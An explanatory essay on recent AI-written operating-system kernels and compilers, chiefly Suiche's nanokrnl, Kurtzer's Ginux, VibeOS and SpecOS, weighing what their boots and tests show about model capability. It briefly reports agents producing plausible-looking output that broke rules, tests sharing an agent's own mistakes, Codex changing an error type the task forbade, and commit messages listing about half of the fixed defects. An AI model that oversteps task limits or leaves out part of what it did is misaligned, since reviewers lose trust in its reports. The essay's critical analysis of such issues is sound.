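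The kernel first gained support for loading unmodified Windows drivers, which used its timers, events, deferred procedure calls and input and output requests. Opus then added user mode, a loader for Windows programs, an in-memory file system and a registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. It also turned on two processor protections that stop the kernel from running code in user memory or reading that memory by accident. By 22 June, Microsoft's `sort.exe`, `choice.exe` and `where.exe` ran to completion. The command prompt, `cmd.exe`, started, ran its command loop and exited, but could not yet carry out arbitrary commands.

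The project ran unmodified Windows programs but wrote its own substitutes for Microsoft's system libraries, such as `kernel32`. Windows programs do most of their work by calling functions in these libraries. According to *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab* (Suiche, 2026), when a program needs a function that the project hasn't written yet, the kernel connects the call to a stub that does nothing and returns zero, and prints the function's name in the boot log. The developer writes that function next, and the program gets a little further. This is an efficient way to find out what a program needs, but a program can finish even though some of its calls did nothing. Zero means success for some Windows functions and failure for others, so a program may continue as if the call had worked.

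In the second post, on 26 June, Suiche writes that nobody had fuzzed the kernel (fed it large amounts of random or malformed input), model-checked it (had a computer explore every state it could reach), or run it under loom or Miri, two tools that look for concurrency errors and undefined behaviour in Rust. Nobody had proved the code correct, and the model had written the self-tests itself. Suiche concludes that the kernel is "not ready to trust". Fable had proposed loom and Miri when Suiche asked it what to work on next, and had picked out the scheduler's locking and the queue of deferred calls as the places where kernels tend to fail.

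### The kernel in July

The project was named nanokrnl in July, and Suiche put it online. Suiche's demonstration page, *nanokrnl*, credits Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 as co-authors and lets visitors type commands into Microsoft's real `cmd.exe`. According to Twinkle's post on Suiche's site, *A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part I*, the kernel now passes 67 self-tests as it boots, and the whole running system uses about 4 megabytes of memory.

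Commands such as `dir` and `whoami` now worked, but on 3 July `dir | sort`, which should send a list of files through a pipe to the sorting program, still failed. Suiche gives two reasons. The first is that `cmd.exe` was sending the list to the screen instead, and Suiche had not yet found out why. The second involves handles, the small numbers programs use to refer to open files and other kernel objects. Windows keeps a separate table of handles for each process (a running program with its own memory), but nanokrnl had one table for the whole system. A handle that one process had just opened for the screen could therefore have the same number as another process's end of the pipe.

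Suiche treats the shared handle table as an obstacle to getting pipes working. It could also be a security problem, because unless the kernel separately checks which process owns each handle, a program could reach another program's open files by trying small handle numbers. This hardly matters for a browser demonstration, but keeping programs apart is one of a kernel's main jobs.

The browser version runs on nanox, a 65-kilobyte emulator that the project wrote for this kernel. Nanox skips the firmware and the early stages of startup, and sets up the first page tables and processor tables itself. Twinkle says it implements just enough of a PC to run nanokrnl and the programs on top of it. Booting in nanox is therefore weaker evidence that the kernel works than booting in QEMU, which imitates a PC for any operating system. The developers compare nanox's results with those from QEMU's processor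 code. In one comparison, they found that nanox lacked BSWAP, a standard instruction that no program had needed until then.

*A Windows Kernel in a Browser Tab, Part III* (Suiche, 2026) reports that on 5 July the kernel had still never run on real hardware. But it could now write a crash dump, a copy of memory saved when the system fails, that Microsoft's debugger WinDbg opened as if it came from Windows. WinDbg checks many details of the file, so this is a demanding test of the format, but it is a much weaker test of how the kernel behaves because nanokrnl fills in some of the Windows data structures only just before it writes the dump. One command that should have listed all four processes stopped after the first. Suiche suspected the debugger, which was running partly under emulation on a different type of processor, but had not yet confirmed this.

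Work on crash dumps also exposed a memory error in the kernel. To save memory to a file, the kernel copied each piece into a newly allocated buffer. But the buffer came from the same memory that the kernel was saving, so it could overlap the bytes the kernel was about to read. The emulator caught the error, and the developers changed the code to send the data without copying it first. Rust requires code that reads raw memory like this to be in an "unsafe" block.

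## Ginux and other operating systems and compilers written by AI

In late October 2026, Gregory Kurtzer released Ginux, a new kernel that can start an ordinary Linux server system with no Linux code underneath. Kurtzer co-founded CentOS and later started Rocky Linux, both free rebuilds of Red Hat's commercial Linux. Kurtzer directed a single task in OpenAI's Codex for eleven days, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The task produced about 139,000 lines of code and tests, mostly in Rust, in 1,037 commits (saved sets of changes). Huxiu's *Linux内核也能造了？* (2026), a detailed account of Kurtzer's technical report, puts the fees for the model at about $8,000, not counting Kurtzer's own time.

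The nanokrnl project also ran outside programs, but it replaced the Windows libraries they call with its own substitutes. Ginux also runs the libraries its programs call, as their distributors compiled them. Ginux is a harder test because more of the code that calls the kernel was written by people who didn't know about it.

### Running Linux software without Linux

A compiled Linux program interacts with the kernel through a fixed set of conventions called the application binary interface (ABI). On a 64-bit PC, for example, a program puts the number 0 in a certain register to request a read from a file, and 1 to request a write. The ABI also fixes the number for each error and the layout of every record passed between program and kernel. Any kernel that follows these conventions closely enough can run the program.

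The hardest program Ginux ran was probably systemd, the first one that Rocky Linux starts. It launches the other services in the right order, tracks their processes and restarts those that fail, all of which requires a wide range of kernel features. Ginux got Rocky Linux 10 as far as `multi-user.target`, the stage at which the usual background services have started and people can log in at a text prompt. The Rocky files came from a container image, a package of programs and libraries without a kernel.

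Linuxiac's *CentOS Founder Builds Linux-Compatible Rust Kernel with AI in Just 11 Days* (2026) adds that Ginux ran selected programs from Alpine Linux. Alpine and Rocky use different implementations of the standard C library, which sometimes make different system calls for the same job. Running programs from both can therefore expose mistakes in Ginux that programs from only one would miss.

### Kurtzer's milestones and acceptance tests

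In *Ginux*, Kurtzer calls the method "Human-Directed Agentic Engineering". The person sets the architecture, the constraints, the milestones and the acceptance tests for each milestone, and decides when to stop. The agent wrote code, built the kernel, ran it in QEMU, studied the failures, revised the code and reran older tests in a loop, without waiting for Kurtzer. Kurtzer worked in a slower outer loop, watching how the kernel behaved and then accepting the result, correcting the agent or changing its priorities.

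Kurtzer chose systemd as an acceptance test because so much else has to work before it will start. Systemd is also hard to start inside a container, so Ginux got its own isolated environments, called domains, before it supported containers. Prakash (2026) reports in *Rocky Linux Creator Built a New "Not Linux" Kernel in 11 Days* that written architecture documents helped keep the agent on course.

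The agent still drifted often. Kurtzer disliked some large blocks of its code but made a rule of not editing them, and closed the code editor so he wouldn't be tempted. He could only correct the agent by giving it new guidance, and it then often deleted the faulty code and tried again. When someone on X asked how to keep an agent on track, Kurtzer said to set a lot of acceptance tests.

The agent kept more than 12,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read closely, so Kurtzer seems to have reviewed mainly the kernel's behaviour. But Kurtzer reports that many failures produced believable output while breaking Linux's rules. Suppose a program opens a file of passwords and marks it to be closed when the process loads a different program. A kernel that ignored the mark would still load the new program, which would print the right output but could also read the passwords. A test that checked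 only the output would pass. Kurtzer lists broken handling of `fork` and `exec`, the calls that copy a process and load a new program into it, among the problems that took experience to recognise.

TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026) reports that Rocky Linux and other real systems exposed bugs that the project's own tests had missed. This is probably because an agent that misunderstands a Linux rule can make the same mistake in both the kernel and its tests. The developers of systemd worked with Linux itself, so their code is unlikely to share that mistake.

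### System calls, speed and security

Linux 6.12 has 375 system calls on a 64-bit PC. Ginux fully implements 82 of them, partly implements 245 and deliberately refuses 48, according to Linuxiac. The full and partial implementations together make up 87% of the interface, but that figure is a generous measure of coverage because a partly implemented call may work for years or fail on the first unusual request. A program can try something else if the kernel returns an error for an option it lacks, but if the kernel silently ignores the option, the program carries on as if it had taken effect. The count doesn't show how many of the 245 calls behave in each way.

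The speed figures need even more care. Huxiu reports a comparison of Ginux and Linux on an Apple Silicon Mac emulating a PC with one processor core and 2 GiB of memory. Ginux brought Rocky Linux to a login prompt in 12.9 seconds and Linux took 42.6, but Ginux had a head start because its kernel was already loaded and its file system cached. The other figures come from sysbench, a standard set of speed tests, and each is the median of nine three-second runs. Ginux was slightly faster on the processor and thread tests and slightly slower on memory, with gaps from a few percent to the teens.

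Nearly matching Linux on sysbench is less impressive than it sounds. The processor test spends almost all its time calculating prime numbers in user mode, where the kernel has little to do, and the memory test is similar. The thread test does exercise the scheduler, but with one core it can't show what happens when several cores compete for the same lock, where a simple kernel would probably fall behind.

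Ginux has no support for physical hardware, graphics processors or NVMe drives, the usual fast disks in modern computers. Kurtzer tested it mainly on a virtual PC with virtio devices, simple, standard devices designed for virtual machines. One virtio disk driver works on practically every virtual machine, whereas a real computer needs drivers for its particular chips, so Ginux does without the hardware drivers that make up much of Linux's code.

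Security is the least certain part of Ginux. All its domains share one kernel, just as containers share the Linux kernel, so one exploitable flaw could open every domain. The design may provide stronger boundaries than Linux containers, as the project claims, but nobody has independently audited the code, while researchers and attackers have spent years looking for ways out of Linux containers. At the usual one to three bugs per thousand lines, Ginux's 139,000 lines would have 139 to 417 bugs. This is a rough guide, since some of the lines are tests and the rate comes from human-written code.

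Ginux runs the controller that manages devices, networking and domains in user mode, outside the kernel, so a crash there won't necessarily crash the whole machine. But the controller is still in the trusted computing base (TCB), because an attacker who took it over could reconfigure the domains.

Kurtzer calls Ginux a research prototype and says that compatibility, security, hardware support and long-term maintenance "remain the real moat" around Linux. Prakash notes that Kurtzer co-founded CIQ, which sells support for Rocky Linux, so he has a commercial interest in that view. Still, Ginux's missing drivers and half-finished system calls are good evidence for his view.

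### VibeOS on a Raspberry Pi

It is hard to know how much Ginux owes to Kurtzer's decades of experience, because nobody has repeated the project with a beginner in charge. VibeOS offers a rough comparison. Kaan Şenol, a computer engineering student at the Polytechnic University of Turin, had built it by January 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5, a considerably older model. In *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code*, Şenol reports writing none of the code and not knowing systems programming.

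The work took about a month with many breaks, or perhaps two weeks of steady effort. Tech Newsday's *Student builds a working operating system with AI* (2026) reports 64 logged sessions on a paid Claude subscription. Şenol split the project into small steps and watched for recurring kinds of failure. When a bug involved more files than Claude could take in at once, Şenol gave the files to Google's Gemini, asked for an explanation in English, and passed the explanation to Claude to fix the bug. Şenol also had Claude reread the logs of earlier sessions, believing this "motivated" it to write better code. A simpler explanation is that the logs gave Claude information about the project it would otherwise have lacked.

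VibeOS has a graphical interface, a code editor, a C compiler, Python, a simple web browser and the game Doom. Unlike Ginux, it runs on a real computer, the Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, as well as in the emulator QEMU. Şenol found it hard to get the USB driver and the Pi's data cache working. The cache is fast memory where the processor keeps copies of data it has recently used. If a driver's command is still only in the cache, a device that reads main memory directly will get old data, so the driver has to make sure the command reaches main memory first. QEMU doesn't imitate this kind of cache, so a driver that leaves out this step can work in QEMU and fail on the Pi.

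Şenol did not get Wi-Fi, the graphics processor or sound over HDMI working on the Pi, and networking works only in the QEMU emulator.

VibeOS has no system calls or memory protection, so a program calls the system's functions directly and can overwrite any part of memory. Şenol writes that "any program can do anything". Doom must have been compiled specially for VibeOS, because a Linux version would rely on system calls that VibeOS lacks. Tech Newsday reports that modern websites routinely crash the whole system, as one would expect if nothing separates the browser from the rest.

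Every program on VibeOS is part of its trusted computing base, because the core doesn't restrict what the other programs can do. A bug in Doom could corrupt the file system, so anyone who stores a file there depends on Doom. VibeOS is still a real operating system, since MS-DOS worked in much the same way, but it lacks several of the most delicate parts of a modern kernel, such as separate page tables for each program and checks on the arguments of system calls. It is therefore better evidence that a model could write device drivers in early 2026 than that it could write a kernel for other people to trust.

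### OSFoundry and its written specifications

Kurtzer and Şenol guided their agents largely by intervening themselves. Zhang and colleagues built OSFoundry to make agents write down a kernel's rules before editing the kernel. This tool puts more of the guidance into documents that every agent shares.

Each task gets a plan, which lists the goals, the files the agent may change, the behaviour it must leave alone and the checks that will count as success. It also gets a specification with three parts:

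- **Function:** what must be true before and after each operation, and what must stay true throughout. A memory allocator, for example, must never have the same page on two free lists.
- **Modules:** what each piece of code may assume about the others, and what they may assume about it.
- **Concurrency:** which lock protects which data, and which steps must happen while a program holds it.

One agent writes these documents after studying the code and questioning the developer. A second writes the code and tests it in QEMU. A third reviews the code, and a fourth revises the documents based on the review. The specifications are in structured English, so people and models can check code against them, but a computer can't prove that the code meets them.

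Zhang and colleagues used the tool to build SpecOS, a version of the teaching operating system xv6. An agent first translated the xv6 source code into about 8,000 lines of specification, and a developer settled the unclear points. The coding agent then turned the specification into about 13,000 lines of C in 259 modules. SpecOS boots in QEMU, runs xv6's usual programs and passes all 70 xv6 functional tests.

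The researchers also had models write each module from an ordinary description, with and without the full source code of the modules it depended on. The specifications gave better results than either approach. With them, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus each got all 259 modules right, and a smaller Qwen model got 90.3%. However, GPT-5.4 also judged whether each module matched the original, including the modules it had written itself. The 70 tests are firmer evidence, although they cover much less than the system's full behaviour.

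SpecOS is weaker evidence that AI can design an operating system than its size suggests, because the specification came from a working one and the models may already have seen xv6's public source code. The team then went beyond the original by adding a graphical interface, with a display driver, shared memory and a window manager. SpecOS ran a game and several other graphical programs, some adapted from an existing collection.

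The agents also sped up some operations. One change lets a new process share its parent's memory until either writes to it, which made a test that starts programs run 3.1 to 4.4 times as fast. Another gives each processor core its own list of free pages, which improved a memory test on four cores by 19.2%. Both changes are well-known exercises for students of xv6, and the agents started from a deliberately simple system, so the gains don't show that they could speed up Linux nearly as much.

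The 11 Linux bugs are a better test of whether AI can work on a kernel that people depend on. OSFoundry fixed nine and Codex fixed five, which gives the figure of 1.8 times. Both used GPT-5.5 and received the same task description. OSFoundry fixed every bug that Codex did, so the two tools differed on only four bugs. If they were equally good, there would be a one in sixteen chance that all four differences would favor OSFoundry. A model judged the fixes for bugs that had no test of their own.

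The specifications may also explain only part of OSFoundry's advantage. In one case, a bug made Linux lose the position of an error in a tracing command. Codex fixed the bug but also changed the type of error, which the task did not allow. OSFoundry's documents had recorded that the type must stay the same, and its agent left it alone. But in another case, OSFoundry's first patch missed the same condition as Codex's, and the reviewing agent caught the mistake. A third success came from a collection of rules about Linux that OSFoundry gives its agents. Codex might have narrowed the gap without any specification if it had been given a reviewer or the same rules.

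Neither tool fixed the remaining two bugs. One was in the code for NTFS, the Windows disk format. Each entry in a list gives the position of a name, which must start immediately after the entry's fixed header. OSFoundry's patch checked only that the position was inside the entry. That prevents reads outside the entry but still accepts a damaged disk that points to the wrong bytes. The other bug involved resizing a table while other code was using it. OSFoundry stated the goal correctly but specified locks that couldn't achieve it, so the agent's code had the same mistake.

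### The Claude C compiler

Kurtzer compared Ginux with a C compiler that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had AI agents write in early 2026. Whole systems depend on compilers as well as kernels, because a mistake in a compiler can put a bug into every program it compiles. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same code for two weeks with little supervision. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000 in fees. The compiler could build a Linux 6.9 kernel that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

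Carlini could let the agents work on their own partly because compilers are easier to check than kernels. C already has test suites, and GCC, the standard free compiler, can be used to check whether a new compiler's results are right. When the agents got stuck on Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed to boot, the fault was probably in one of the new compiler's files, so different agents could look for different bugs. Kurtzer could not mix Ginux and Linux files this way because the two kernels share no internal structure.

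The new compiler needed GCC's help to build Linux. A PC starts the kernel in an old 16-bit mode with a tight limit on code size, and the compiler's output for that part was too big. Carlini explains in the announcement that GCC compiled it instead. The demonstration also relied on an existing assembler and linker, because the agents' own versions still had bugs. The programs the new compiler produced were slower than GCC's output with all optimisation turned off.

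Soon after the release, users reported that on some machines the compiler failed on "hello world", a beginner's program that prints a greeting, because it couldn't find some of the standard header files the program needs. Building Linux could not have exposed this problem, because even a very large test checks only the features it uses, and the kernel comes with its own headers.

### Drivers, firmware and hypervisors

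There is little public evidence of AI-written hypervisors or firmware in real use. Companies may have some that they haven't disclosed, but the documented cases are mostly experiments or changes to existing systems.

A Linux driver from May 2026 came closer to reaching ordinary users. It reads the temperature sensors in one of AMD's chipsets, the support chips on a PC's main board. Jihong Min submitted it with a note crediting help from Codex and GPT-5.5. *Linux Kernel Development with Codex CLI* (2026) attributes a substantial share of the work to the agent, though Min reviewed the code and signed off on it. Linux maintainers were still reviewing the driver a few days later, so it isn't yet evidence that an AI-written driver is in wide use. Its job is modest, but a driver like this normally runs in kernel mode.

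Agents have also repaired kernels that people wrote. *Debugging a Microkernel with AI Agents* describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find and fix seven bugs in how GNU Mach, a long-established microkernel, runs on several processors at once. The work took less than a week on a $100-a-month subscription. Before the fixes, the kernel passed one of 11 tests with two processors. Afterwards, it passed all 14 tests in a larger suite. The results are encouraging for such a difficult kind of bug, but 14 tests can easily miss timing errors.

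Newer kernel projects include topkernel's *Rux*, a Rust kernel whose developers want complete compatibility with Linux programs. Another is *vibix*, an experiment in which AI agents act as manager, researcher and engineer, with the long-term goal of building a full operating system. These goals are not evidence that either kernel can run as much outside software as Ginux.

### Outside software that the new systems handled

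The table leaves out programs that each project wrote for itself.

| System and model | Outside software | Changes or help needed | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginux (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Rocky Linux 10 up to a text login; selected Alpine Linux programs | No changes to the programs | QEMU |
| nanokrnl, first called ntoskrnl-rs (Claude Fable 5, then Opus 4.8) | None at the first boot; later `cmd.exe`, `sort.exe` and other Microsoft programs | No changes to the programs, but the project wrote substitutes for Microsoft's libraries | QEMU and the project's own emulator |
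| Claude C compiler (Claude Opus 4.6) | Compiled Linux 6.9 for three processor families | GCC compiled the 16-bit startup code for PCs | The compiled kernels boot on x86, ARM and RISC-V |
| SpecOS (built with OSFoundry) | xv6's 70 functional tests; some adapted graphical programs | Small source changes to the graphical programs | QEMU |
| VibeOS (Claude Opus 4.5) | Doom | A version compiled for VibeOS | QEMU and a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W |

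## What a successful boot shows about a model

Suiche concludes from the 38-minute kernel that models can write load-bearing code. The argument for this is spread over the two June posts and goes roughly like this:

1. A kernel boots only if its code obeys many hardware rules at once.
2. The model obeyed those rules without copying an existing kernel.
3. The result is the kind of code that whole systems depend on.
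4. So models can write load-bearing code.

The step about copying is wrong as Suiche words it, but a weaker version is plausible and probably enough for the argument. The conclusion is harder to judge because "models can" is vague. It might mean that a model has written such code once with an expert's help, or that anyone who asks for such code can expect to get it.

### How much a boot checks

A successful boot is impressive because the model has to get many rules right at once. Suppose booting depends on 100 separate rules, and a model has a 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the model gets each rule right only 95% of the time, the chance falls to 0.6%. Nobody knows the real number of rules, and the compiler and the host tests had already caught some mistakes in Fable 5's kernel, but luck is still a poor explanation for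 its passing on the first boot. The model was probably getting individual rules right nearly every time.

However, a boot checks only the rules that would stop the boot if the kernel broke them. Fable could have put the three system-call entries in the wrong order and still passed all 14 self-tests. The number of rules also depends on how much the kernel does. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in 35 minutes from an approved plan. It boots in QEMU to a command prompt and has a file system and two simple programming languages. But it never turns on interrupts after it boots, so a late interrupt acknowledgement can't freeze it. Its disk driver repeatedly checks whether the disk is ready instead. It also has no scheduler, page tables or user mode.

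Fable's kernel handled timer interrupts, built page tables and switched between threads, so its first boot is better evidence than a boot of TinyMonOS. But booting may reveal few of a kernel's mistakes. Monperrus counted seven defects in TinyMonOS's boot loader and core kernel code. A test that booted the machine revealed only one, and the agent found five by reading its own code. Seven is a small sample, and a kernel that did more would probably have failed more visibly.

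### Whether there was anything to copy

*Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes the model's work as engineering judgement on a problem "with no prior solutions to copy", but also says that the model's plan copies the layout of the Windows kernel.

Fable had plenty of material on kernels to learn from. The source code is public for Linux, xv6 and the BSDs, a family of free systems descended from Unix. ReactOS, a volunteer project that has been rebuilding Windows as free software since the 1990s, divides its kernel into much the same parts as Microsoft's. *Windows Internals*, a long-running series of books, describes how the Windows kernel works, and Microsoft documents the functions that drivers call. In 2006 Microsoft also gave universities the source code for much of the Windows kernel. Hobbyists have published hundreds of kernels, many written in Rust and based on the same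 few online tutorials. It's hard to know from outside which of these were in Fable's training data, but the data for a model trained on a large part of the public internet probably included most of them.

Suiche's evidence that the model was reasoning comes mainly from its comments. In one, Fable explains that raising the interrupt request level takes a single instruction, so it is fast enough to do every time the kernel takes a lock. Suiche reads this as the model working out a consequence for speed from a fact about the hardware. That may be right, but Windows already works this way, so the model could also have learned the explanation in training, along with the design.

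The claim that there was nothing to copy is more plausible if it means a whole kernel. There may have been no public example of a small Windows-style kernel in Rust that Fable could have reproduced from start to finish. That leaves three explanations for where the code came from:

- **Copying text:** the model reproduced existing code, perhaps with new names or translated from C into Rust.
- **Recombining known designs:** the model wrote new code for mechanisms that other kernels already use, and made them work together.
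- **Inventing new designs:** the model came up with mechanisms that no earlier kernel had.

A code-similarity check could test for copying. Universities use programs that detect copied student work even if the student has renamed the variables, although translation from C to Rust would probably defeat most of them. Some similarity is also inevitable, because two people who follow the same processor manual will write nearly the same table entries, and any Windows-style kernel has to use Microsoft's function names. Shared mistakes, identical comments or identical arbitrary numbers would be stronger evidence of copying. Anyone could look for these in Ginux and TinyMonOS, because their source code is public. Monperrus also published the full transcript of the TinyMonOS session. Readers can use it to check whether the agent downloaded someone else's code, but not what the model memorized in training.

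Having a model write a kernel for an unfamiliar processor would help show how much it relies on memory rather than understanding. Researchers could design a processor after the model's training had ended, give the model a manual and an emulator, and change details that every kernel programmer knows. For example, bit 0 of a page-table entry could mark a page as absent instead of present. A model relying on memory would tend to set the bit for pages that are present, even though the manual says to clear it. Comparing the model's success rate on this processor with its rate on an ordinary PC would give a rough measure of how much familiarity had helped. Even a perfect result would show only that the model can apply known designs to new hardware. To test whether it can invent new designs, researchers would need a problem that existing designs handle badly, and experts to judge the answer.

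For now, recombination seems the best explanation for these kernels. Their designs are recognisably old, but their parts had to fit together in ways that pasted code rarely does. Kurtzer says only that Ginux shows "the rapid integration of established systems mechanisms".

Recombining existing work is probably enough for the argument, since code that other systems depend on has to be correct but doesn't have to be original. Linus Torvalds started Linux after studying Minix, a teaching system, and nobody takes this as a sign that he couldn't write a kernel. Originality does matter for Suiche's prediction, in the second June post, that models will write the firmware, drivers and kernels for the new kinds of chips of the next ten years. A new chip comes with a manual but little or no existing code, so a Windows-style kernel for an ordinary PC is weak evidence of how well a model would do there.

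### Why other people's programs are a better test

The 38-minute kernel is a weak example of code that systems depend on, because it couldn't run a separate program. The later nanokrnl and Ginux are better examples, since both run programs that other people compiled.

A test is useful evidence only if a faulty kernel would be likely to fail it. Suppose a correct kernel always passes its author's own tests, but a faulty one also passes them 80% of the time because the tests share the author's misunderstandings. Passing then multiplies the odds that the kernel is correct by 1/0.8, or 1.25. If a correct kernel always runs a program written by someone else, but a faulty one does so only 20% of the time, a successful run multiplies the odds by five. These percentages are invented, but someone else's program probably is the stronger test.

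A bug in the toolchain for TinyMonOS shows how a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. If each item in a list takes up 4 bytes, item 3 should start 12 bytes from the beginning. The agent's assembler mishandled this multiplication, so programs calculated the wrong position. The tests still passed because programs used the same wrong position to store an item and to fetch it, and so got the right item back. The bug showed up only when a program built with these tools ran on Linux and tried to read a list that the kernel had written. It looked in the wrong place and couldn't open its input file.

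Running outside programs is weaker evidence if the developers chose those programs in advance and kept changing the kernel until they ran. This is largely what happened with `sort.exe` on nanokrnl and Rocky Linux on Ginux. It was a sensible way to build a kernel, but it means the same programs were used both to develop the kernel and to test it. A better test would be to run 100 randomly chosen Linux programs on Ginux for the first time and count how many work without changes to the kernel.

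The programs were also benign. `sort.exe` requests what a normal program needs and never tries to read another program's memory. Running it successfully shows that a kernel is compatible with Windows, but is little evidence of whether the kernel can contain a hostile program.

Nobody depends on either kernel yet, so "code that whole systems depend on" has to mean code that does the same job as kernels people do depend on and is hard to write in the same ways. Ginux fits that description fairly well, because it had to meet systemd's requirements and the agent couldn't change systemd to make the job easier.

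### Successes without a count of failures

People rarely post about a kernel that didn't boot. If a model had only a 5% chance of producing a working kernel and 20 people tried, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeded. That person's post would look much the same as one about a model that succeeds 95% of the time.

The newsletter *Ignore Previous Directions* gives a rare account of an unfinished project, which appears to be a hypervisor written with an agent. Its guest systems can see some virtual devices but can't use them yet, and support for guests with several processors is only partly done. Still, the project got much further than an attempt some months earlier, and the author says the work is cheap and takes only "a little steering". Readers who see only finished projects miss both the remaining gaps and the progress between attempts.

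A successful project's public history can leave out many of its failures. Monperrus had ten agents search the TinyMonOS transcript for every defect in the system that the original agent had found and fixed. They found 113, of which the project's public commit messages mentioned only 59.

This problem affects claims about how often models succeed much more than claims about whether they can succeed at all, because one real success shows that it is possible. The successes come from two companies' models and from people who worked separately, so a single fluke can't explain them. Ginux took so much time and money that a long series of abandoned versions is unlikely. Retrying the 38-minute kernel in secret would have been much easier, but the short run also makes the result easy to check. Someone could give 50 new agents the same one-line instruction, run the same outside tests on each kernel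 and publish all 50 results. At 38 minutes each, the runs would take about 32 hours of agent time.

### What the experts contributed

Kurtzer doesn't think the model could have built Ginux alone. The technical report, as quoted by Huxiu, says that unguided "vibe coding", in which a person describes what they want and accepts whatever the model writes, was not suitable for the project. It warns that this approach leads to code that seems to run but has a weak structure. Kurtzer had to identify the parts of Linux's behaviour that programs really rely on and work out what systemd's failures meant. The report adds that AI can help less experienced engineers with limited tasks, such as writing tests or exploring unfamiliar code. Kurtzer thinks engineers still need experience to choose the right abstractions and to notice when something that works in one part of the system puts the whole at risk.

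Kurtzer's opinion is informed, because he watched the agent for eleven days, but he didn't test it by running a second agent without guidance. GPT-5.6 was also already behind OpenAI's latest model when Ginux came out, as Prakash points out.

The smaller projects suggest that a model needs much less help to reach a first boot. Suiche gave Fable one line of instructions. Monperrus set the goals for TinyMonOS, answered a few questions and otherwise let the agent work. Both are experts, and choosing a realistic goal takes some expertise, but neither seems to have corrected the agent's design every few hours. Şenol intervened often in VibeOS but didn't know systems programming. So expert direction probably matters most for what sets Ginux apart from these systems, especially its size and its compatibility with a large amount of existing software.

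An experiment could measure this by running the same model with the same acceptance tests and putting a kernel expert, a beginner or nobody in charge. Tests partly record expertise, so if the agent did nearly as well on its own, other people could reuse much of Kurtzer's contribution. If it did much worse, the credit for Ginux would belong to the combination of Kurtzer and the model.

### The work after the first boot

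After the first 38 minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 took another eight days to get a few Microsoft programs running. Similarly, TinyMonOS's agent spent 35 minutes on the operating system, then 6.2 hours replacing the existing compiler, assembler and linker with its own.

The Linux developer Jarkko Sakkinen estimates that writing the code takes about 1–5% of the time spent on a kernel patch. If that's right, a model that wrote the code instantly but did nothing else would save at most about 5%. This is one person's estimate, and it describes changes to a mature kernel, where a developer has to understand a lot of old code and convince other people that the change is right. Writing a new kernel with no users involves far less of both.

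The long debugging undermines the 38-minute figure more than the claim about models. A model did most of the debugging too, and fitting a kernel to Microsoft's programs is arguably closer to ordinary systems work than the first burst was. But people should judge the speed of AI-written kernels by the time it takes to reach something useful, which for nanokrnl was at least a week.

### METR's time horizons

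Systematic tests avoid some of the problems with individual success stories, because the testers choose the tasks in advance and count the failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises its results as a "time horizon". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve to each model's results, which predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has roughly this form:

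`chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)`

Here `t` is how long the task takes a person, `h` is the model's time horizon and `b` is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If `t` equals `h`, the model's chance of success is 50%. A 27-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take an expert 27 hours. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for 27 hours. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

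*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The growth rate seems more reliable than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

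The kernels look like longer tasks than that. Nobody has timed an expert writing the same 5,100 lines, but someone who finished 200 lines a day would need about five weeks. A few published successes on tasks this long don't contradict METR's results, because a model can sometimes complete tasks far beyond its horizon. If a model has a horizon of 27 hours and succeeds on 80% of tasks a fifth as long, the formula gives it about a one in eight chance on a task of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Extending the curve that far is risky, though, and the models that wrote the kernels were older than the best ones in METR's report.

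The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and the kernels resemble those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster recent progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that answers in those fields are easy to verify automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for results that pass a check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

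Models do less well when success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

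In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) also finds a large gap inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derived from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores from a different index to METR's scale, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

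The division of work in Ginux fits this pattern well. The agent handled the part with checkable results, making the kernel pass the next test. Kurtzer did more of the work that METR's harder-to-score tasks are meant to measure, such as deciding what the tests should be and whether a convincing result was good enough.

### How much to conclude from a boot

A boot and a record of the session show that a coding agent has at least once written a kernel that obeys the hardware rules needed to start. It is also well established that agents extended nanokrnl and Ginux until they ran some software that other people had compiled. Models can therefore write more than web pages and small games.

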